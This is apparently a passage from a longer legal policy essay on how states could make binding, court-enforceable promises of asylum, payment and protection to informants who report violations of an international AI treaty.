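Older treaties on dangerous technology do little for informants. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) notes that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspection rules do not protect an informant from his own government. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors a right to interview staff at the sites they visit, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites this as a precedent for interviewing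 AI researchers. However, that right does not make it safe for staff to answer.

The UN Security Council went further in Resolution 1441, which it adopted in November 2002 when it suspected Iraq of hiding weapons programmes. Iraq had to give inspectors private access to anyone they wanted to interview. The inspectors could hold the interviews outside Iraq, without Iraqi officials present, and could help interviewees and their families travel there. The resolution was binding, so Iraq had a legal duty to let these people go.

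The clause allowed but did not require the inspectors to "facilitate" travel, and it did not oblige any other state to admit a scientist, support him or let him stay. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, was reluctant to use the power and said that his team was not a defection agency. The invasion of March 2003 began before the inspectors had interviewed anyone abroad, so nobody knows whether Iraq would have let whole families leave, or what would have happened to relatives who stayed behind.

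The AI laws now in force address a different danger, that of employers punishing people for speaking up. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company may not retaliate against staff who report that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk", or that it has broken the Act. Roughly, a catastrophic risk could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. An employee who faces retaliation can sue, ask for an injunction, and recover legal fees if he wins.

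SB 53 covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An electrician who noticed an unexplained hall full of AI chips would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also limits who can receive a protected report, chiefly to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or someone in the company with authority over the employee or the problem. It would not protect a safety researcher in San Francisco who told treaty inspectors what she could have told the Attorney General.

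The European Union's rules are broader. Its 2019 whistleblower directive protects employees, contractors, job applicants and suppliers' staff who report breaches of EU law they learned about through work. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation. Since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. An employer that dismisses someone after a report has to prove that it had another reason.

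But the directive leaves national rules on classified information in place, and the AI Act does not cover systems that exist only for military, defence or national security purposes. These protections are therefore weakest for informants on secret state programmes, which other countries would most want to hear about.

Informants can enforce both laws because the defendant is usually a company, which has no sovereign immunity, and the employment is not secret. A legislature also made the promise in public, so nobody has to prove that an official had the authority to make it. However, neither law would move anyone to safety, so they help people who can go on living where they are.

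| Adopted text | Who promises | What it promises | Relocation or employment? | Foreigners abroad? | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1441 (2002) | The Security Council, by imposing duties on Iraq | Private interviews, possibly abroad and with family | Travel, but no asylum or support | Yes, Iraqis | The Security Council |
| EU directive of 2019, applied to the AI Act | EU member states, through national laws | No retaliation for reporting | Employment | Any nationality, but the remedies are of little use outside the EU | The informant, in national courts |
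| SB 53 (2025) | California | No retaliation for certain safety reports | Employment | Nothing specific to them | The employee, in court |

### What drafts and bills would add

The proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act would extend job protection nationwide. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and House members introduced a matching bill. It would protect employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, breaches of federal AI law, or serious dangers to the public. Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. The bill does not appear to have become law, and even if enacted it would not help a foreign researcher who had to flee.

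The older example of a promise of safety in another country is the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, which campaigning lawyers, scientists and doctors drafted in 1997 and revised in 2007. States have never negotiated it. It would require people to report violations and bar their governments from prosecuting them for doing so. An informant in danger at home would have a right to asylum in the other member states, and could appeal to the treaty's agency if a national authority penalised him for his report.

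The most detailed AI equivalent is a 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban the largest training runs, restrict some research, and move any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to a site that inspectors monitor. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for this does not exist yet.

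Informants matter to this plan because small projects are hard to see from outside. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres of around 10,000 chips, but that finding them may become quite difficult below 100 chips. Research is even harder to detect. They cite an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the new methods behind two leading models.

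Under Article X of the draft, a "Covered Whistleblower" is anyone who in good faith gives the coalition or a member state credible information about a violation. Employees, officials, suppliers and researchers all qualify, and so do relatives and close associates who are at risk. Member states would have to:

- prevent retaliation of every kind, including prosecution, violence and restrictions on movement
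- treat non-disclosure agreements as void where they would block a report
- offer asylum or humanitarian protection to informants and their families
- provide travel documents and coordinate safe transit

This is much more than California or the EU offers, and more than Resolution 1441 offered, because some state would have to take the informant in. But the draft does not settle which state, and if every member has the duty, each can leave it to another. The draft also does not provide a stipend, housing, a job, a new identity or a minimum period of protection. Neither does PL-110, which the drafters cite as a precedent. Their other American precedent, the Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of 1992, offered up to 750 visas to scientists with expertise in weapons and other advanced technology.

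Scher and colleagues considered paying informants but left it out of the text because it "may be seen as paying citizens to defect on their own countries". That is a fair political worry about paying for the information itself, but a poor reason to leave out living costs for someone who has had to abandon a career and a home.

Asylum may be harder to get than the draft implies. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people with a "well-founded fear of being persecuted", and the authors accept that covering AI informants might require an amendment or a further agreement. The home state would presumably call its action an ordinary prosecution for revealing secrets, and a host government that wanted good relations with it might be glad to agree.

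The draft makes mistreatment of an informant a violation, but only a member state can file a complaint. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer. If that fails, the complaining state can go to the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. If the Council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. None of this compensates the informant, who would have to persuade a government to take up her case and then hope it did not drop the complaint in exchange for something else.

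Suppose an engineer reports a hidden data centre in her own country and reaches another member state, which gives her a residence permit and an allowance but stops the allowance a year later. The host has not broken the draft, which never mentions an allowance. She would be in much the same position as the Does were in 1997. If her host were the United States, a court would ask who had promised the money and with what authority.

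Other papers on verifying AI agreements treat protection more briefly. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) argues in general terms that an international programme could deter countries from cheating by making detection more likely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives asylum guarantees as an example of informant protection, and rates such programmes as highly feasible within a year. That rating seems right for a reporting channel, but optimistic for asylum guarantees that an informant could rely on.

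Scher puts informants first among his methods for finding secret projects, and suggests offering asylum to them and their families. He calls the Securities and Exchange Commission's reward scheme a "direct model" for paying informants, though a treaty body could copy the scheme only if the treaty also let that body impose fines.

| Draft or bill | Who would promise | What it would promise | Relocation or employment? | Foreigners abroad? | Who could enforce it |
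|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (2025 bill) | US Congress | No retaliation for AI reports | Employment | Nothing specific to them | The worker, through the Labor Department and then a federal court |
| Model Nuclear Weapons Convention (1997, revised 2007) | Member states and the treaty's agency | No prosecution or retaliation; asylum | Both | Yes | The informant, by appeal to the agency, and member states |
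| Scher and colleagues' draft AI treaty (2025) | Member states | No retaliation; void non-disclosure terms; asylum and safe transit | Both, without financial support | Yes | Member states, through the Executive Council |

### Who would see the report

An informant also needs to know who will receive her information. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, she could report to the coalition's technical body, which would have to keep a confidential channel, accept anonymous reports, and reveal her identity only when strictly necessary. But a later paragraph of the same article requires that body to give the United States and China all the information it receives that is relevant to compliance, and forbids it to filter or withhold anything.

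For an informant in either of those countries, the two rules conflict. If a Chinese engineer reported a secret Chinese project, or an American engineer an American one, the technical body would apparently have to pass the report to the accused government. The confidentiality rule might let the body withhold the engineer's name, although the draft does not settle this. Withholding the name may not help much, because only a few people will know about a secret project, and the details of the report may show which of them talked.

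The draft treaty also allows an informant to go straight to the rival government, though at home that would look like spying. If the rival was the United States and an intelligence officer secretly promised to support her in return, the *Totten* rule might well keep her from suing on the promise, unless the treaty or an American statute made an exception.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) has the most practical proposal for how informants could contact inspectors. The usual tools for private communication do not protect someone whose computer is compromised or whose desk is under a camera, so each side would regularly send relevant staff to a nearby building that the inspectors control. Every visit would last the same time, so its length would not reveal who had spoken to the inspectors at length.

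A government hiding something would try to leave the people who knew about it off the list. Inspectors could compare the list with publications and social media, and the staff who did attend could report that colleagues were missing. Even so, the paper acknowledges that a determined state might defeat the scheme by telling very few people and choosing loyal ones. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini, but secrecy may get easier as AI systems take over more of the research, because fewer people will need to know what a project is for.

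Inspectors would also interview researchers who had not come forward. Scher and colleagues suggest letting the researcher's home state oversee these interviews to guard against misconduct by foreign interviewers, and Scher repeats the suggestion in his 2026 paper. This worry is reasonable because American and Chinese officials would be questioning each other's scientists and might try to recruit them or extract trade secrets. But any home-state official who sat in would hear every answer. Iraqi scientists had better terms in 2002, at least on paper, because inspectors could insist on seeing them alone.

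## Terms of a binding and reviewable promise to an AI treaty informant

The draft AI treaty offers an informant asylum but no money, and only a government can complain if she is mistreated. For a state to do better, the answer to each of the seven questions the roofer faced would have to be yes. The terms below are for the United States, because American cases show in most detail how such promises fail. They assume a treaty that limits some AI training runs and a technical body that receives reports.

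### The promise and who signs it

John Doe relied on the phrase "security for life", and the Princess relied on a percentage that turned out to mean "up to" that percentage. An AI treaty informant's memorandum should specify the exact yearly payment, how it rises with prices, how long it lasts, which family members it covers, and how far her own earnings reduce it. It should also list every ground on which the government may stop paying. If the list leaves out budget cuts, a letter citing them, like the one the Does received in 1997, would be plain evidence of a breach.

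The witness protection statute, in Title 18 of the U.S. Code, is a useful model. It requires a separate signed memorandum with each protected adult, so an informant's husband would still have his own agreement if the couple divorced or she died.

The informant can't safely keep a copy of the memorandum while she is still in her job, and if the agency holds the only one, she has to rely on her opponent's records in a dispute. The office that signs the memorandum should therefore lodge the original under seal with a registry outside the agency and give her a reference number to memorise. The registry need not open the envelope. The clerk of the court that would hear any dispute is the natural choice. A registry in a neutral country would be more independent, but it would involve another government that could leak.

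To settle who has authority to make the promise, the statute should name one office whose signature binds the United States, regardless of that office's internal instructions. Witness protection comes close to this, since the Attorney General can delegate the initial decision to protect someone only to certain senior officials and one other Justice Department employee.

A short list of officials who can sign protects public money and lets the informant know whose signature to ask for, but it slows approval. The Princess's handler needed two days to get his superiors' answer about her monthly pay. An informant whose employer has just noticed the missing files may not be able to wait that long.

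In an emergency, the witness protection statute lets the Attorney General protect a person first and sign the memorandum afterward, "without undue delay". An AI statute should set a deadline, perhaps 30 days, and standard terms that apply automatically if the office misses it. Otherwise the government would be negotiating with somebody already in its safe house, as the CIA did with the Does.

### A duty that an American court will enforce

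Putting the duty only in the treaty would probably fail in the United States, for reasons the Supreme Court set out in *Medellin v. Texas* (2008). The United States had denied 51 Mexicans convicted in state courts, including José Medellín, their rights under a treaty on consular help. The International Court of Justice ruled that American courts had to reconsider their cases, and President George W. Bush told the state courts to comply. The Texas courts refused, and the Supreme Court sided with Texas.

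Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that the United States had an obligation under international law. But American courts apply a treaty as law only if Congress passes a statute to implement it, or if the treaty itself conveys an intention to take effect without one. Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions. Roberts read those words as a commitment to future political action, and pointed out that the Charter did not use "shall" or "must". The Charter's only remedy for an injured state is an appeal to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. Roberts took this as further evidence that judges were not supposed to enforce the court's decisions.

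The draft AI treaty has a similar weakness, since complaints go from one government to another through an Executive Council. Stronger verbs in the treaty would help only a little because, as Roberts noted, courts presume that even a treaty that takes direct effect gives private people no right to sue. A sympathetic President could not solve the problem with an order either, because the Court held that Bush's memorandum did not bind Texas. The treaty should therefore require each member that offers resettlement to pass a statute, and the technical body should not tell informants to rely on that member until the statute is in force.

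The wording of the statute matters a great deal. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 provided that the government "shall pay" health insurers a share of certain losses, set by a fixed formula. The programme ran a deficit of more than $12 billion, and each year Congress barred the responsible agency from using its funds to cover it. Four insurers sued, and the Supreme Court held in *Maine Community Health Options v. United States* (2020) that the government still had to pay. Two weeks later, in a related case, the government's lawyers quoted the Court's description of the duty as "neither contingent on nor limited by the availability of appropriations" in a *Joint Status Report* (2020). That August the Federal Circuit (2020) applied the ruling to another subsidy in the same Act and upheld judgments of about $360,000 and $1.2 million for two more insurers.

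Under the witness protection statute, the Attorney General "may" protect a witness. A prisoner known as JS lost his place in the programme in 2010 for contacting people he was not allowed to contact. He said that nobody told him who those people were until he had lost his internal appeal. The federal appeals court in New York held in *JS v. T'Kach* that he had no due process claim over his removal, because the Attorney General could grant or refuse protection as he chose and JS therefore had no property interest in it. One judge agreed but found it troubling that Congress had guaranteed procedures while leaving no court able to enforce them.

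An AI statute could avoid both problems with a sentence like this:

> The United States shall pay and protect an eligible informant on the terms of the informant's memorandum, whether or not Congress appropriates money for that purpose in any year.

Congress could later repeal the statute, which is a reason to have a signed contract as well. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for breaking contracts with savings banks after Congress outlawed accounting methods that regulators had promised to allow. A later Congress could change the policy on informants, but the government would probably have to pay damages to informants who already held a memorandum.

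### Displacing the Totten bar

None of this would help if a judge had to dismiss the claim on the pleadings. Congress would have to change the rule expressly, as Justice Stevens thought it could, because a promise in the memorandum not to rely on *Totten* might be void if Scalia was right about jurisdiction. The clause might read:

> No court shall dismiss a claim under this Act on the ground that it depends on a secret relationship with the United States.

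The clause should cover anyone who reports a treaty violation, whether to the treaty's technical body or to an agency of a member state. Informants who go to the technical body don't look much like spies. But the draft treaty also allows them to go straight to a rival government, and a court might treat that as espionage, which Rehnquist's opinion in Tenet v. Doe doesn't define. Ordinary spies would still be unable to sue over their secret agreements.

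A second clause has to deal with the state secrets privilege, because in 2005 the U.S. Supreme Court treated it as separate from the Totten bar. The State Secrets Protection Act of 2008 would have stopped the government from using the privilege to end a case. According to Greene's *Codify to Clarify* (2025), the bill passed the Senate Judiciary Committee but never came to a vote of the full Senate. Attorney General Michael Mukasey warned that the President would veto it, and questioned whether Congress could alter the privilege at all, because he thought it had roots in the Constitution.

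Greene reports wider agreement that Congress can at least set the procedure for handling a claim of privilege. Lifting the Totten bar goes further than procedure, so the constitutional objection would certainly come up.

The executive would have signed every promise the clause covers, which is the best answer to the objection that judges who decide spies' claims intrude on the President's control of intelligence. An official answerable to the President would have chosen the informant, agreed the terms and accepted the tribunal in advance. A President who disliked the arrangement could tell the office to sign nothing more. In *Medellin*, Roberts repeated Justice Robert Jackson's statement that the President's authority is greatest when he acts with Congress's authorization, and the President would have that authorization each time the office signed.

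### Consent to be sued

The Tucker Act already consents to money claims, and a "shall pay" statute would fall within it. But other sections of the U.S. Code's *Title 28* could still keep an informant out of the Court of Federal Claims, and each needs a few words to override it:

- **Treaty claims.** The court cannot hear a claim "growing out of or dependent upon any treaty" unless Congress provides otherwise. The Supreme Court read similar words narrowly in *United States v. Weld* (1888). The claim there was for money from an international award, but the right to it came from an act of Congress, so it was not a treaty claim. An informant who relied on a statute would probably be safe for the same reason. Congress should not leave it to "probably".
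- **Pensions.** The court cannot hear a claim for a pension, and a monthly payment for life looks rather like one.
- **Nationality.** Another section of the U.S. Code contains the rule, raised in Guong's case, that a foreigner's own country must let Americans sue it. Versions of this rule, quoted in *Ferreiro v. United States*, go back to 1868. An informant may come from exactly the kind of state that does not allow such suits, and she will be its citizen for years after she arrives. Congress has already made an exception for tax cases.
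- **Time.** She has six years from when the claim first arises. If the government quietly stopped raising her payments with prices in her second year, she could lose that claim before the larger breach happened. The clock should stop during any internal appeal.
- **Other suits.** The court cannot hear a claim while the claimant has a suit over the same matter in another court. If she asked a district court to restore her guards, she could lose her claim for the money.

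A single sentence could set aside the first three rules for claims under the Act. The rule on parallel suits instead calls for one tribunal that can decide claims for both the money and the guards.

### A tribunal that can open the file

Congress could give these cases to a small panel of sitting federal judges with secure premises and cleared staff. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges the Chief Justice picks from the district courts, has worked roughly this way since the late 1970s. But it usually hears only the government, so it is a better precedent for keeping secrets than for settling disputes.

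Judge Kleinfeld worried about what an observer can infer from a lawsuit. To address this, the panel should keep its list of cases secret and use pseudonyms even in its own files. It should publish only yearly totals and any general rulings with the details removed.

Cleared lawyers are useful only if they can see the documents. Under the new terms the judge would decide what they needed to know, whereas the CIA decided this for Hale and Alaniz. The claimant could choose from a standing list of cleared lawyers paid by the fund, since few informants will find a firm willing to work unpaid for years. If the agency persuaded the judge that even cleared counsel should not see a document, a special advocate could handle that document, as in the British closed hearings.

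The panel would then have to decide how far to defer to the agency. It has no reason to defer on whether the government made the promise and whether it kept it, because those are ordinary questions about a document and a set of payments, and the agency is a party to the dispute. But if the informant thinks she needs a guard at her door and the agency thinks an alarm is enough, the judges are unlikely to know better than the agency. The 2008 bill would have had judges give "substantial weight" to the government's account of what disclosure would harm, and that standard would suit disputes over security methods too.

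The hardest decision is whether the danger to the informant has passed. This is partly a prediction, so the panel should give the agency some deference. But finding that the danger has passed is also the agency's easiest excuse for saving money. The agency should have to give its reasons and evidence, and the panel should overturn the decision if no reasonable official could have reached it.

Congress has considered making the government's promises to protected witnesses reviewable. According to the court in *JS v. T'Kach*, a 1982 bill would have let a witness contest his removal from the program before a magistrate judge, who would decide whether he had substantially broken his memorandum of understanding with the government. A district court could then have reviewed that decision, and ordered a remedy if the Attorney General was the one who had broken the agreement. The Justice Department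 opposed those provisions, and Rudolph Giuliani, then a senior official there, testified on its behalf. A later bill dropped them and became the present law. A drafter of similar terms for AI treaty informants could start from the 1982 bill's wording.

Two more rules would stop the agency from winning by staying silent. If it withholds or has destroyed a record it ought to have, the panel may assume that the record supports the claimant. In the *Monarch* case, the judge did not draw that inference from the CIA's refusal to answer. The secrecy of an informant's file should also expire unless the agency justifies it again every few years, a limit that Field's rule lacked. Attorney General Merrick Garland's 2022 memorandum on the state secrets privilege, which Greene describes, already requires departments to report periodically on whether a claim of privilege is still necessary.

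### Money set aside in advance

The insurers won, but only after suing and waiting for the Supreme Court, which a family in hiding could not easily do. The government should therefore put the money into a separate fund when it signs the memorandum. The statute has to authorise this explicitly, because American officials generally may not commit money before Congress provides it.

Some invented figures show the scale. Suppose that the government promises an informant aged 42 a payment of $60,000 a year, rising with prices, and expects her to live to 85. If the fund earns 3 percent a year after inflation, it needs this much on the day of signing:

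$60,000 × (1 − 1.03⁻⁴³) ÷ 0.03 ≈ $1.44 million

At 2 percent, the fund for one informant needs about $1.72 million. A hundred such informants would cost between $144 million and $172 million, and a pooled fund would also balance those who live longer than expected against those who die sooner. The officials who later run the programme would save nothing by cutting an informant off, because they could not spend the money on anything else.

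The informant also needs support during a dispute. Judge Lasnik refused to order payments to the Does during their case, which lasted more than five years. Under the new terms, the payments would continue until the panel ruled, and if she lost, she would have to return them only if she had lied. If the agency won after a year, she would have received $60,000 that she was not owed.

Finally, the agency must not be able to buy a release from its promise when the informant is desperate, as the CIA tried to do with the Does and the War Department did with de Arnaud. A release should be valid only if the informant had her own lawyer and the panel approved it. American judges already approve settlements for children and in class actions, where one side may similarly be in no position to refuse.

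### When an international body makes the promise

An informant might prefer a promise from the treaty's technical body, which is less likely than a government to abandon the promise after an election. But international bodies usually have immunity from national courts. Under a 1946 convention, the United Nations is immune from all legal process unless it waives its immunity. The same convention requires the UN to provide a way to settle disputes over its contracts.

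An international body can fail in its duty to provide a forum for claims and still be immune from suit. After UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, the UN rejected the victims' claims for compensation. A US federal appeals court held in 2016 that the UN was immune even though it had given the victims no way to settle their claims. The Supreme Court has since narrowed the immunity of some other international bodies in American courts, mainly for commercial activity, but a promise to protect an informant may not count as commercial.

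The memorandum itself therefore has to contain an arbitration clause. The clause should name who appoints the arbitrators if the body refuses to, where they sit, and how they protect secrets. The body should also waive its immunity in advance so that the informant can enforce the award. Agreeing to appear before a tribunal and agreeing to obey it "are two different things", as Roberts wrote in *Medellin*, so the clause needs to include both commitments. Alternatively, informants could use an existing tribunal. The International Labour Organization runs one in Geneva that hears staff complaints against dozens of international bodies, and the AI treaty could accept its jurisdiction over informants too.

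This arrangement would also fit European human rights law better. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights accepted the European Space Agency's immunity, partly because the workers who wanted to sue it had another reasonable way to bring their claims.

The body can pay money, but it can't issue a residence permit or provide police protection, so it would need agreements with host states before it promised anything. The informant should be a party to the agreement that covers her. Even then, if the host were the United States, she would need the statute described above to enforce an award against it in an American court. The treaty should also exempt her file from any rule that requires the technical body to share what it receives with the leading member states.

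### Hypothetical: ten years of support, then a letter

In this invented example, a 42-year-old engineer works at a data centre in a country that has joined the AI treaty. The operators have told inspectors that one cluster is used for weather forecasting. She notices that it is training a large AI model that they should have declared. She tells an American intelligence officer, who promises her a home in the United States, a new name and $60,000 a year for life. Inspectors find the training run where she said it was. The Americans resettle her with her husband and son and pay her for ten years. Then they write to say, with regret, that the budget no longer covers the payments. She is now 52 and cannot explain her career to an employer.

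Under *Totten*, the court dismisses the informant's claim on the pleadings, whether she bases it on contract, estoppel or due process, because it depends on a secret arrangement with an intelligence officer. She can probably keep the $600,000 she has already received.

*Totten* might not bar the informant's claim if she had reported openly to the treaty body and the State Department had resettled her under a public programme. She would still need a statute that created a duty to pay her and an official with authority to promise lifetime payments, and today she would have neither.

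**The witness protection statute** may not cover the informant. It protects witnesses for the federal government or a state in official proceedings about organized crime or other serious offences, and a report to treaty inspectors is not obviously such a proceeding. If she is admitted because she also testified in an American prosecution of the people who smuggled the chips, she will have a signed memorandum. But the statute lets the Attorney General pay living expenses for as long as he thinks "warranted", so stopping them may not be a breach. She can file a grievance inside the programme.

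She cannot go further. The Tenth Circuit (2001) gave a man named Boyd the same answer about his removal that Casso, the organized-crime witness, had received. People whom the Attorney General turns away do no better. The claimant in *Golder v. Holder*, the dismissed case mentioned earlier, said that the programme refused him and that he was then paroled into the middle of his "danger zone", where somebody recognised him and beat him severely. He lived in Belgium for nine years before his extradition. The U.S. District Court cited the clause that protects the government from liability for such decisions.

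Under the proposed terms, the intelligence officer would have had to send her request to the named office, which would have signed a memorandum and filed it. When the letter came ending her payments because of a tight budget, she would give a cleared lawyer her reference number, and the payments would continue while a panel reviewed the memorandum. The memorandum would promise her $60,000 a year for life, which the government could end only if she committed a serious crime, knew that her report was false, or earned more than a stated amount. She would win because a tight budget is not one of those grounds. On the earlier figures, the fund would still hold about $1.25 million for her.

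Different facts would change the result. If the memorandum had promised support for ten years, she would rightly lose. If the agency had withdrawn her guard because a new government in her home country had pardoned people like her, the panel would probably accept that decision, but her payments would continue. If she had trusted the officer's word and never asked for a memorandum, she would get the standard terms, because the officer knew she had made a report and the office missed its deadline.

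### Which terms have a precedent

| Term | Closest working precedent | What is untested |
|---|---|---|
| A statute under which the government "shall" pay | Insurers' successful suits under the Affordable Care Act | Its use for a secret promise |
| Signature by a named office | Witness protection memorandums | A rule that the signature binds whatever the internal instructions |
| Sealed original with an outside registry | None among these schemes | The whole term |
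| Clause displacing *Totten* | None; Stevens thought that Congress could enact one | Whether it would survive a constitutional challenge |
| Consent to suit whatever the claimant's nationality | The exception for tax cases | Its use for informants |
| Closed hearing with cleared lawyers | British closed hearings; cleared counsel in *General Dynamics*, where secrets twice got out | A trial of an agent's claim through to judgment |
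| Full review of the promise, deference on methods | The Princess's trial, for the first half | The combination, which Congress rejected for protected witnesses |
| Separate fund | The SEC's fund for informants | A fund with no fines coming in |
| Interim support | Temporary witness protection before the paperwork | Support during a dispute |
| No release without a judge's approval | Settlements for children and in class actions | Its use against an intelligence agency |
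| Arbitration with an international body | UN commercial contracts; the Geneva tribunal for staff | Its use for informants |

Most of these terms have been used before, though not for informants. The two most important, the sealed original and the clause displacing *Totten*, have no real precedent. A government could try the sealed original now, at little cost and without legislation. The clause needs an act of Congress, and an informant probably couldn't be sure of it until the Supreme Court had upheld it.

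### Objections

#### Exposure of sources

In 1779, George Washington told his chief of intelligence that one spy's name and business had to stay secret, or the Americans might "subject him to some unhappy fate". Clement and colleagues cited this in the government's brief in *Tenet v. Doe* to defend the absolute protection that Rehnquist's opinion then required.

The proposed terms wouldn't guarantee secrecy. A registry clerk, a few judges and some lawyers would know things that only the agency knows now, and one of them might talk. But nearly everyone who sues will already have left, and their old employers will have noticed, for example, that an engineer and her family disappeared shortly before inspectors arrived. The remaining risk is mostly to the agency's methods, and the panel would defer to the agency on those.

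Secrecy this strict may also not suit a treaty. An intelligence service recruits a few people it has chosen, but an inspection scheme needs strangers to come forward, and they will want to know in advance that the promise will be kept. Some risk of exposure is reasonable in exchange for that assurance, but a legislature should decide openly whether to accept it.

#### Invented claims

A tribunal that cannot hear witnesses in public could be easier to fool with a false claim, and William Lloyd probably invented his contract with Lincoln. But the registry would have defeated Lloyd's claim, because a claimant needs an envelope or a logged report. Closed hearings also weaken "graymail", since a threat to reveal secrets has little force when the public cannot hear them.

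Someone with a genuine memorandum might still have made a false report. If the agency paid only when inspectors confirmed the violation, an honest informant could lose everything, because a state that learns of an inspection could wipe the machines in an afternoon. A better rule is that she must have had reasonable grounds for her report, and that the agency can stop paying only if it proves she knew it was false. Some liars would still be paid under this rule, but paying only the standard living allowance, with no reward, would limit what they could gain.

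#### Payment that taints testimony

The accused state would say that the Americans bought the evidence. That accusation is a serious problem if the payment depends on the result, as it did for the Princess, who wanted a share of every seizure. A living allowance set by a published scale, and paid whether or not the inspectors find anything, gives an informant much less reason to exaggerate. American prosecutors already call witnesses whose rent and living expenses the government pays, and juries can take those payments into account.

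The treaty should require the technical body to tell whoever judges the evidence that the informant receives support, without revealing where she lives. Inspectors should treat her report mainly as a reason to examine chips, power records and training logs, whose value as evidence does not depend on her honesty.

The remaining complaint is political, and worry about it led Scher and colleagues to leave payments out of their draft. An allowance is harder to portray as a bribe from a rival if it applies to informants from every country and is set in the treaty, which every member has accepted.

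#### The promising state is the violator

The terms so far assume that the United States wants the informant's report. But if an American engineer reports an American laboratory, her government has a reason to prosecute her. Its promise would therefore give her little protection, especially if the office that signed it answered to the people she had accused.

The promise to her must therefore come from somebody else. The treaty body should hold the fund, outside the control of any single member, and at least two other states should agree in advance to take informants. She should be able to choose between them, and to move to the other and keep her payments if the first becomes unsafe. The United States would also have to make it lawful to report a violation to the treaty body, because otherwise she could face charges for revealing secrets.

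The same terms would protect a foreign engineer living in the United States. Ten years after her arrival, Washington might want a new agreement with the country she informed on, and that country might ask it to stop supporting her in return. A fund in another country would keep paying her, but it could not stop the American government from withdrawing her guard or declining to renew her papers. A tribunal's order would help only if that government were willing to obey it.

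The hardest case is a violation by one of the two leading powers, since few smaller states would want to shelter a person whom the United States or China was demanding back. Arbitration clauses and sealed envelopes do not help with that. A host would need other members to agree to share the cost and the diplomatic pressure before anyone knew which country the informant would come from.
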